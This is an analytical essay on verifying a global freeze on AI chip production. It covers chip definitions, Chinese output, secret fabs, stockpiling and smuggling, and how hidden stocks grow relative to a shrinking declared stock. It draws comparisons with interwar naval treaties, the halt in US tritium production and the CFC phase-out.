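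### What counts as an AI chip

Inspectors can't enforce a ban on AI chips until the parties agree on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave the precise definition to an annex. Their treaty mostly avoids the problem because its limit on unmonitored computing power applies whatever the chips are called. That works in data centres, but factory inspectors need a rule they can apply to each product before it leaves the production line.

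Scher and Thiergart borrow the test that the United States uses for export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker sells it for data centres. The first version, in 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the links on the H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later the government dropped the test for link speed and added the one for performance relative to size. Under a freeze, companies would have a much stronger incentive to find such gaps, because chips outside the definition would be the only new ones anyone could buy.

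A freeze could use a simpler test and ban any package that combines a processor with HBM, which inspectors could check with an x-ray. Scher and colleagues expect that today's AI chips would be identifiable by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But some AI chips use memory built into the processor instead of HBM, including Cerebras's wafer-sized processors and chips that Groq has sold. These chips had a small share of the market when HBM was available, but designers would put much more work into them if a freeze banned HBM.

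A limit on die size would cover some of these chips, but it would also cover Nvidia's largest gaming processors, whose dies are nearly as big as the H100's, and some large server and network chips. Designers can also split a processor into small dies and join them in the package, as AMD does in its MI300 series. Such a processor would get past a size limit, but a rule on packaging or HBM would still cover it.

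The most workable definition would probably count a chip as an AI chip if it contains HBM, exceeds a performance limit, or puts more than a certain area of advanced silicon in one package. Gaming cards would remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor consumer hardware if people could pool gaming cards for a large training run, but they expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone gathering that many. The risk would grow during a long freeze unless the agreement also capped the performance of gaming cards, because they would keep improving while AI chips did not.

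### China's own production

China makes its own AI chips, so a freeze needs inspectors there as well as in Taiwan and South Korea. Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by about half. The main plants of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are well known, but outsiders have to guess how many of their wafers went into Huawei's Ascend chips rather than phone processors, what share of the dies worked, and how much Huawei relied on dies and memory it had bought abroad earlier.

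An error of that size matters much more under a cap. If Huawei made 4% of the world's output in 2026, which is more than Epoch expected, that would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and a 50% error would be about 650,000. That is a small part of the world's stock, but it is a fifth of a 3.3 million annual cap and nearly a third of the roughly 2 million that China held at the end of 2025. A rival that trusted outside estimates could badly misjudge how fast China was catching up.

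Verifying a freeze only requires confirming that Huawei has stopped making AI chips, which inspectors could do if they were allowed into SMIC's fabs, the packaging plants and the factories trying to make HBM. Closing the fabs would be easier to check from outside, but they also make the processors in Huawei's phones, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept their closure while TSMC kept supplying Apple.

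Tracking EUV machines is of little use in China. ASML has never been allowed to sell them there, and SMIC makes Huawei's chips with older machines that take more steps per wafer. There are far more of these older machines, and they also make ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by extending their trade rules to chips made with processes as old as 28 nanometres, but the rules then also cover a huge number of harmless products.

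Koopmanschap and Barten believe that controls on new chips would work today, since governments could always fall back on halting production. However, they say they haven't analysed how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The concentration of production in Taiwan and South Korea makes factories outside China easy to find, but it doesn't help with mutual checking, because the companies there are mostly from countries allied with the United States. Chinese inspectors would need the same access to TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron that American inspectors would have at SMIC.

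### Small hidden factories

Baker names three ways to make chips in secret: making more than reported at a declared fab, keeping undeclared machines there, or building a secret fab. Inspectors at known plants have some chance of catching the first two, but finding a secret fab requires a different kind of search. Checking a known plant's layout regularly during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, would help inspectors find hidden rooms.

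A chip freeze would need to give inspectors strong rights to visit suspicious sites from the start. The IAEA's older nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite them. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The agency later gained stronger rights to visit suspicious sites, and Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger system.

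Chip plants are in some respects harder to hide than nuclear ones. Far fewer companies can supply the equipment, so a hidden fab has to get its machines from sellers that governments can watch. But inspectors can detect traces of uranium at some distance from an enrichment plant, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI hardware.

A secret fab could be small. Suppose a government wanted to make 100,000 H100-equivalents a year using chips like Nvidia's A100 from 2020, each worth about 0.32 H100-equivalents. It would need about 310,000 good dies. If 30% of the dies worked, that would take around 1,450 wafers a month, while large fabs process tens of thousands. The difficulty is that even a small fab needs nearly the same range of machines and skills as a large one. The government would also have to make 1.6 million HBM stacks a year and package the chips, unless it had saved parts from before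 the freeze.

Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a whole supply chain would be very difficult, and that tracking critical equipment could probably prevent it for years. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, saying that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today. Wasil and colleagues are less definite, and list hidden manufacturing as the obvious way to evade fab inspections. These studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Peter Barnett, who worked on Wasil and colleagues' paper, has written other papers with Scher, and Koopmanschap and Barten base their framework partly on Scher's work. The strongest evidence of the difficulty is that China has spent years and enormous sums copying the supply chain in the open, and still depends on foreign machines and memory.

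The danger increases with time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued during a freeze, a model that needs 3 million H100-equivalents for a month would need only about 110,000 three years later, close to one year's output from the small fab. They also worry that capable AI could help a government find other ways to make chips, a risk that has grown since they wrote in 2024. AI may also weaken the checks. Baker and colleagues warn that projects with fewer human staff have fewer potential whistleblowers.

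Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden fabs do, because a fab will always be larger and easier to find than the smallest data centre that could break the rules. This is plausible, though they don't compare the sizes of actual buildings. Chips from a secret fab also have to run somewhere. By their figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 100 megawatts, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide. Splitting the chips among a hundred sites of 1,000 would probably prevent satellites from detecting them, but would also mean building, powering and staffing a hundred secret sites.

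## Stockpiling and other ways to evade a freeze

A government can get more computing power than a freeze allows, without a secret factory, by keeping some existing chips and parts out of the count. It can buy heavily during negotiations, leave chips out of its initial declaration, or later remove chips from the declared stock by smuggling them or falsely reporting that they have failed. American export controls on chips for China have already provoked several of these tactics, so there is some evidence of how well such tactics work.

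### Buying before the rules apply

Diplomats take months or years to negotiate arms agreements, and the talks rarely stay secret. Anyone who expects a freeze has good reason to order as many chips as possible before it starts, and breaks no rule by doing so.

The best-documented surge of this kind involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024 the US government announced new controls on HBM sales to China and gave sellers until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). That was about 61% of the 11.4 million stacks it had supplied directly by September 2025. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascend chips of all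 types in all of 2025.

Buyers also had more than a month's warning. According to a report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, the plan for the controls leaked to the press in August 2024, four months before they took effect.

Chinese firms have exploited a similar gap in the rules on chip-making equipment. When the United States tightens its controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers use the delay to rush-order years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stockpiled equipment in 2024 because it expected the US government to blacklist it, which didn't happen. A freeze agreed between Washington and Beijing would also leave time for stockpiling if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each needed time to pass their own laws.

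World output of finished AI chips probably couldn't jump in a few months, because a wafer takes about three months to process and supply is already tight. But even at the 2026 rate of about 33 million H100-equivalents a year, four months' notice of a freeze would let factories add 11 million, equal to a fifth of the stock at the end of that year. A determined buyer could also outbid others for a larger share of that output.

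### Stored dies and memory

A party can also stockpile parts and assemble them later, as Huawei has done. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. A report quoted by Tom's Hardware gives a figure of more than 2 million, and Tom's Hardware says the orders went through shell companies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies and an older type of foreign memory in several samples of Huawei's 910C.

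Each 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make about 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues think China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from all suppliers, enough for about 1.6 million chips. They say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the stored dies. According to TrendForce, industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that Huawei believed it had stored enough memory for a year of production.

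Such a stockpile takes up very little room. About 80 dies the size of the 910C's fit on one wafer, so 2.9 million dies would fit on about 36,000 wafers if no dies were defective. At 25 wafers to a box, that is under 1,500 boxes. Stored wafers draw no power and need hardly any staff.

Huawei has probably used most of its TSMC dies by now. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, to depend much more on dies made in China. It is harder to say what happened to the memory. Even if every Ascend chip that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 had used eight stacks, Huawei would have needed only 10.5 million of the 13 million. The other 2.5 million could have gone to other chip makers, been lost to packaging defects, or still be in storage. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of memory by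 the end of 2025, but if all 2.5 million stacks are in storage, they would be enough for about 300,000 more 910Cs. Knowing exactly how many stacks Samsung delivered wouldn't show what happened to them.

A freeze would therefore have to cover loose dies, memory stacks, half-finished packages and memory inside other products, as well as chips. Patel and colleagues describe intermediaries who supplied China with HBM attached to chips that didn't work, a trade they believe has since stopped. Destroying stored parts, or sealing them under inspection, should be easier to negotiate than destroying working chips, because nobody is using the parts yet. If a party hid its parts successfully, the remaining barrier to making more chips would be packaging, which is a weaker control point than the memory plants.

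### How much is missing from today's counts

When the freeze starts, each party has to list its chips in a baseline declaration. Scher and colleagues expect voluntary lists to fail because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Public records could reveal only a large omission. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

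Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the "other" owners include dozens of small cloud firms, national laboratories, and companies that buy their own hardware. A government with legal powers could identify most of these owners fairly quickly. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's survey of large data centres has located only about 15% of the stock, although it didn't look for small sites.

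Honest mistakes can be as large as the gap. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of outdated Oracle figures that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Chips in transit are another gap in the count. Nvidia and other sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and Epoch's main figures leave out the sellers' unsold stock. On the day a freeze began, millions of chips would be in warehouses, on ships or on assembly lines, and an owner could leave them out of a count more easily than chips already running in a known building.

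Researchers have studied smuggled chips more than any other part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates to reach its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch adjusts this for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, and gets about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells, and gets about 700,000.

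The assumed detection rate matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is thin. Epoch bases it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two other estimates of smuggling are broadly similar to Epoch's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the running total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch's grey-market model follows it closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count.

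The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about how many chips two governments could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says the project expects them to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. The scenario assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5%. The project also estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Both estimates rely on the scenario's deliberate assumption that the American government does its part well, which a treaty couldn't count on.

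Growth in total AI computing power has been shrinking the share that comes from smuggled chips. If nobody had smuggled any more after 2025, Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 1.2% of the 53 million in place at the end of 2026. A freeze would stop the total from growing, so the smuggled share would no longer shrink in this way.

### Chips that leave the declared stock later

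Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments control new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. That holds only if every declared chip stays where inspectors can see it.

Scarcity would make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. Under a freeze nobody could buy new chips, so owners in countries with weak enforcement would get very tempting offers for the chips they had.

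The smugglers in known cases were often ordinary businesses. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and says that most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed used shell companies abroad. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch still counts it among the smuggled chips. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. So at any time, public estimates omit some diversion that investigators already know about.

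False reports of dead chips could become a bigger problem than smuggling, because inspectors would expect chips to fail during a passive build-down. If 3% of a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents really failed each year and owners reported 5%, they could hide about a million working H100-equivalents in the first year. After five years the total would be 4.8 million, or 9% of the original stock, which is several times what the AI Futures Project expects China to hide at the start. Inspectors couldn't easily dispute the 5% figure, because nobody has measured how often today's chips fail as they age.

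Scher and colleagues would close this route by counting a broken chip as working until officials have certified its destruction. Chips reported lost in fires or shipwrecks would also still count as working if the owner couldn't produce them. The rule would make attrition visible, because the declared stock would shrink only after inspectors had examined the dead chips. Inspectors would need to check that the processor and memory were still on the board, so that owners couldn't keep those parts for repairs.

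### Why hidden chips matter more as the declared stock shrinks

A chip hardly wears when it is switched off and stored in a dry room, although its contacts can still corrode. A hidden stockpile therefore stays nearly the same size while the declared stock falls.

If a share h of all chips is hidden at the start, and a share s of the declared chips is still working, then

hidden chips ÷ remaining declared chips = h / ((1 − h) × s)

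The table shows hidden chips as a percentage of the declared chips that remain. With 3% hidden and the declared stock down by 80%, that percentage is 0.03 / (0.97 × 0.2), or about 15%. For the stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, 1.6 million would be hidden and 10.3 million declared ones would remain.

| Hidden at the start | Declared stock down 17% | Down 50% | Down 80% | Down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
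| 1% of all chips | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3% of all chips | 4 | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| 5% of all chips | 6 | 11 | 26 | 53 |

The ratio can be much worse for a single country. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's stock. If China declared none of them and its declared chips then fell by 80%, the hidden chips would have two and a half times the computing power of the remaining declared chips.

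The same problem came up in the online discussion of Greenblatt's proposal to destroy a share of each side's chips. He thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within about 5%, partly because he didn't expect either side to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist. A critic pointed to the gap between estimates of Huawei's output, and doubted that governments would do better than independent researchers within the next few years. The critic added that if a treaty is meant to destroy 90% of a rival's chips but misses 5% of them, the rival keeps about 15% instead of 10%, half as much again as intended. (If the 90% applies only to the chips on the list, the rival keeps 14.5%.)

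The critic's doubts about counting look justified for China. CAIS Action Fund's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, about a quarter of the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues gave for 2025. The stored TSMC dies may explain part of the difference, but Patel and colleagues also say the 200,000 figure is far from accurate. Greenblatt's 5% is more believable for TSMC and Nvidia chips, because the factories and first buyers keep detailed records.

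Hidden chips are less of a problem in the early years of a slow build-down because so few declared chips are removed. If 3% of declared chips fail each year, the declared stock falls by only 26% in ten years, and hidden chips that began as 3% of the total equal about 4% of what is left. An 80% fall would take more than fifty years. The problem becomes serious if governments speed up the decline with a compulsory retirement age. If the parties scrapped every declared chip at six years old and made no new ones, 1.6 million hidden H100-equivalents would eventually be the only AI chips left. Allowing 3.3 million new H100-equivalents a year would keep the declared stock at about 20 million, and the hidden chips would equal only 8% of it.

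How much the ratio of hidden to legal chips matters depends on what the parties fear. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. On that view, 1.6 million hidden H100-equivalents are as dangerous on the first day of a freeze as ten years later, apart from improvements in algorithms. But the ratio matters if the worry is that a cheating state would gain a decisive lead over everyone else. In the AI Futures Project's plan, the supply of legal, monitored computing power keeps growing, partly so that a secret project falls further behind. Astral Codex Ten reports that hidden chips would then take more than a decade to bring a decisive advantage. That estimate doesn't apply to a freeze, because the legal stock would shrink. A member of the team behind the plan made a similar point online about a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. A secret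 project with 100,000 GPUs would confer little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but it might confer one if the other chips were gone.

### Running a hidden stock wears it out too

In the same online discussion, a supporter of dismantling the industry said that secret projects would also lose chips to wear. If GPUs mostly break after about five years of use, a project that can't buy replacements will soon be in trouble. The supporter also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find such a project, and expected the other powers to bomb it.

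The point about attrition is correct, but it relies on the same five-year figure that makes a passive build-down look fast. At a failure rate of 3% a year, a secret project running all its chips would still have 86% of them after five years, and at 9% it would have 62%. The project could also run only some of its chips and keep the rest as spares. If it had 1.5 million H100-equivalents and ran 500,000 of them, a 9% failure rate would use up 45,000 a year, and the spares would last 22 years. Secrecy would make repairs and good cooling harder, so the real failure rate might be higher.

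Detection is a more serious problem for a secret project than wear, because chips are useful only when they run, and running them makes them easier to find. To stay hidden, the project would have to split its chips among small sites, as would the owner of chips from a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot undisguised sites with more than about 10,000 H100s from their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Running half a million chips at 1,000 per site would take 500 sites.

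Chips in storage give off no such signals. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. But the owner gets no use from stored chips until it openly breaks the agreement. A stockpile therefore does little for secret research during a freeze, though it could shorten a breakout considerably.

### Countermeasures and their limits

A cut-off date earlier than the announcement would remove most of the reward for rushing to stockpile. The governments could agree privately that chips made after a certain day don't count as legal stock, and owners would have to surrender those chips or place them under seal. Factory records make it possible to date each chip, as this rule requires. The buyers would want compensation, since they did nothing wrong, and this would be expensive. If a B200 costs $40,000 and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, paying for four months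 of output at the 2026 rate would cost about $176 billion. It would be cheaper to hold all new chips at the packaging plants from the day the talks become public, and release them if the talks fail. Neither method helps if the plan leaks early, as the plan for memory controls did.

Most of the counting would depend on a register that lists every chip by serial number. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a press investigation, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines. Because server labels aren't enough, inspectors would have to read an identifier from the chip itself, and ideally check a hard-to-copy secret key stored inside it.

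Factory sales records are the best way to test whether a register is complete, because the other side's government can also compare them with its own intelligence. They have already exposed at least one large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of its sites covered only about 86,000. It is unclear from these figures where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Records also become less reliable with each resale. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says American rules already require exporters to trace the final users but enforcement has gaps, and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries.

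An amnesty might bring some smuggled chips into the open. Epoch notes that selling them isn't illegal within China, so exporters have the most to fear from a declaration. The United States could promise not to prosecute exporters over chips declared by a deadline. Washington might find it hard to accept rewarding lawbreakers, but a baseline that leaves out a third of one party's computing power isn't much use to the other.

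Location checks could reduce smuggling after the freeze began. In the most common design, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make companies verify where their AI chips are, and would allow on-site audits instead for machines that aren't connected to a network. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends layering several controls of this kind, because the grey market has grown so quickly that any single one probably wouldn't hold.

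Location checks have a particular weakness in a freeze because a chip in storage doesn't reply. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refuse to install the software, and they think inspectors need physical access to chips for now. The checks would still be useful if the rules treated a missing reply as a reason to visit. Inspectors could then use the register to list the chips that haven't replied and work through that list, and owners with legitimate spares would have to show them the chips.

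Informants are probably the best way to find chips that were never registered. Much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from brokers who talked to reporters. Rewards could be generous and still be small compared with the value of the hardware. A tenth of the price of 10,000 H100s, at about $30,000 each, would be $30 million. But a government could store its own chips in a military depot with only a few people knowing, and those people would risk prison or worse by speaking. Rewards are therefore likely to work better against companies and traders than against the states that signed the agreement.

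## What earlier production freezes did to existing stocks

No government has frozen AI chip production, so the best evidence on how owners would treat their existing chips under a freeze comes from freezes on other things. Navies paused battleship building between the world wars. The United States went 15 years without making tritium, an ingredient of its nuclear weapons. Nearly every country stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Congress cut off the supply of new machine guns to American civilians. The results differed a lot, mostly because only some owners could make their old stock last.

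### Battleships between the wars

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped nearly all building of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) for ten years. According to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, within a fixed total tonnage. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

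Most of the early reduction came from scrapping. The American, British and Japanese navies listed the 50 ships they would keep. With a few exceptions, they had to disarm the rest within six months and destroy them within eighteen.

The pause in building removed almost no further tonnage. American tonnage rose from 500,650 to 525,850 when two new battleships replaced two older ones, and British tonnage fell 4% when two new ships replaced four. The three navies had no other ships to scrap before the pause ended, because the treaty tied the scrapping of each old ship to the completion of its replacement.

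That link caused trouble when the parties met in London in 1930 and extended the pause to the end of 1936. The London text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a navy keep an old ship until it was replaced, even if the ship was due for scrapping under the Washington schedule, so extending the freeze also extended the ships' permitted lives. To shrink the fleets anyway, the parties chose nine ships to remove, five of them British, three American and one Japanese. The nine made up 16% of the three navies' combined tonnage, based on the Washington lists. Three of them could be kept as training ships with much of their armour and armament removed.

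Nobody could stockpile battleships in secret, since each took years to build in a large shipyard, but governments did bargain to save ships they had already started. The Washington treaty let each party convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into large aircraft carriers. It also did not cap the number of warships of 10,000 tons or less with guns of up to eight inches, and navies then built many cruisers right at those limits. In a chip freeze, manufacturers could similarly turn to gaming cards if the freeze left them uncapped.

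The treaty's most useful feature for a chip agreement is that it regulated individual ships. Each party knew which ships the others would keep and which they would give up, and had to announce every new keel. In a refit, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old ship, but most navies couldn't give it bigger guns or thicker side armour. A chip agreement would need similar limits on upgrading old hardware, on top of any compulsory retirement age. It would also have to require owners to scrap old chips even when no replacements were coming.

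Unequal stocks were also a problem for the naval bargain. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States partly because its chief delegate saw that the Americans would have to cut theirs. Japan later gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Because battleships were slow to build, the other powers had some time to respond.

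### Tritium and the arsenals that were supposed to fade

A few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, make the first stage of a nuclear warhead explode with much greater force, which sets off the main explosion. Britain's Trident warhead yields about 100 kilotons as designed but only 0.3 kilotons without tritium, according to a 2020 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

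About 5.5% of any stock of tritium decays each year, and no owner can slow this down. After t years the share left is

2^(−t/12.3)

where 12.3 years is the half-life. Warheads therefore need fresh tritium every few years, and a country that stops making it will eventually have to retire warheads to keep the others working.

The United States stopped making tritium unintentionally in 1988, when the Department of Energy shut its last working tritium reactor, at Savannah River in South Carolina, after a series of leaks and safety violations. That December, *The Tritium Factor*, a workshop held by the Nuclear Control Institute and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, brought together people who wanted to make the halt a deliberate policy. They explored whether the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to stop making tritium and then cut their arsenals at the rate the tritium decayed.

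The plan has the same form as a passive build-down of chips and had much of the same appeal. Neither side would have to give up a large part of its arsenal on the first day. SIPRI's essay reviving the idea adds that both sides would lose the same share at the same time, slowly enough that either could pull out if it saw the other cheating. Hoarding tritium would also be pointless, because a secret store decays just as fast as a declared one.

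Opponents said that a shortage would weaken the American deterrent. Supporters of a halt also faced practical problems. A state with a five-year reserve holds about a third more tritium than its warheads need, so a halt wouldn't affect any warhead for five years. American officials also thought they could get emergency supplies from Britain, France or Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*. SIPRI's essay says that India and Pakistan may have weapons that don't use tritium, and that they would probably be the hardest states to bring in.

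*Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991), a draft report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, contains the best analysis of the reserves. They calculated that if every warhead needed the same amount of tritium, a permanent halt in production would force the arsenal to shrink at the rate tritium decays. But the United States was already retiring thousands of old warheads, whose tritium could be reused in others. On their estimates, the existing supply would last until 2000 with an arsenal of 12,000 warheads, or until 2014 if a further treaty cut the arsenal to 4,000 by 2010. They accused the Department of Energy of inventing a five-year reserve requirement to justify restarting its reactors.

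Some officials had warned of a tritium shortage as early as the summer of 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*, but no shortage forced the United States to retire its nuclear arsenal. The government spent about $1.5 billion trying to repair the Savannah River reactor and gave up in March 1993, as Physics Today's *As Arms Race Ends, DOE Pulls Plug on Tritium Production* (1993) reports. That August, *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, estimated that the reserve and the tritium from dismantled weapons would last until 2012. Plans to keep a larger arsenal later made that date earlier, and production resumed in 2003 in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Civilian Reactor Produces Tritium*.

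The table compares warhead counts from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) with the amount of 1988 tritium that would have remained after decay alone. The last column is calculated from tritium's half-life, and its 2008 figure excludes the production that had resumed by then.

| Year | Warheads in the US stockpile | Warheads, % of 1988 | Tritium left without new production, % of 1988 |
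|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 23,205 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 11,511 | 50 | 75 |
| 1998 | 10,732 | 46 | 57 |
| 2003 | 10,027 | 43 | 43 |
| 2008 | 5,273 | 23 | 32 |

In the first five years after the reactor closed, the United States cut its warheads by half, while tritium decay would have required a cut of only a quarter. The end of the Cold War explains that fall much better than the closure does. By 2003 the share of warheads remaining matched the share of tritium remaining, but this overstates how tight the supply was, because the count includes warheads stored without their tritium. The government then halved the stockpile again by 2009, after production had resumed. Tritium decay limited how many warheads the United States could have kept, but political decisions determined the actual number.

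So the proposal never got a real test, because no treaty ended production and the one long halt coincided with cuts that were deeper than decay required. *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation* (Kalinowski and Colschen, 1995) proposed adding tritium to a future ban on making nuclear materials. Writers on disarmament still raise the idea, but no nuclear state has taken it up.

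AI chip stocks would be harder to shrink through a production freeze than tritium stocks. A chip stock that lost 3% a year would take 23 years to halve, nearly twice as long as tritium takes. Chip owners can also slow their losses, and chips hardly age in storage.

The experience with retired warheads probably carries over to chips. A government short of chips could take them from less important work, just as the Department of Energy took tritium from surplus warheads. The five leading AI developers used about 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a frozen stock lost 9% of its chips each year, which is a high estimate, it would take about 13 years to shrink to 30% of its starting size. At 3% a year, it would take about 40 years. Until then, governments could in principle keep AI development supplied at its original level by taking chips from all other uses.

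The ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which diplomats have tried for years to negotiate, is a closer match in one respect, because it would stop production but, according to SIPRI's essay, leave existing stocks at their present high levels. These materials last for thousands of years. The recognised nuclear powers, with the possible exception of China, have in effect stopped producing them already, and this alone has not reduced their stocks.

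### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the standard coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and also to make foam. CFCs break down the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have ended more than 99% of the production of the substances it controls, according to *Polluting the Protocol* (2024) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime.

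The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, but has never dealt with the disposal of chemicals already in old equipment, foams and stockpiles, which specialists call banks. These banks still exist decades after the production ban, and nobody knows exactly how fast they have shrunk. A study in *Nature Communications*, described in Cooling Post's *Call to recover and destroy existing CFC bank*, found that the banks of the two main CFCs were larger than international assessments had suggested, partly because countries seem to have underreported production. It estimated that leaks from the banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by six years.

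Subtracting losses from reported production gives a fragile estimate of the remaining stock, because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If the world reports making 100 units of a chemical and 95 have leaked away, the estimated stock is 5 units. If true production was 103 units, the stock is 8, so a 3% error in the records means the stock is 60% larger than estimated. Estimates of an old chip stock would have the same weakness if they relied on production records and assumed failure rates, without inspectors counting the chips.

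Developing countries had more time to phase out CFCs, and their output was still growing when the United States and the European Union banned production in the mid-1990s. The Environmental Investigation Agency dates the first wave of smuggling to this gap between phase-out schedules. The Union of International Associations' *Preventing illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances* says buyers of smuggled CFCs in rich countries mostly wanted them to service existing refrigeration and cooling equipment, and that smuggled new CFCs were cheaper than legally recycled ones. It puts the black market at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by the industry group EFCTC, gives up to 38,000 tons for the mid-1990s. Both figures are rough because they rest on market gossip and seizures as much as on any count.

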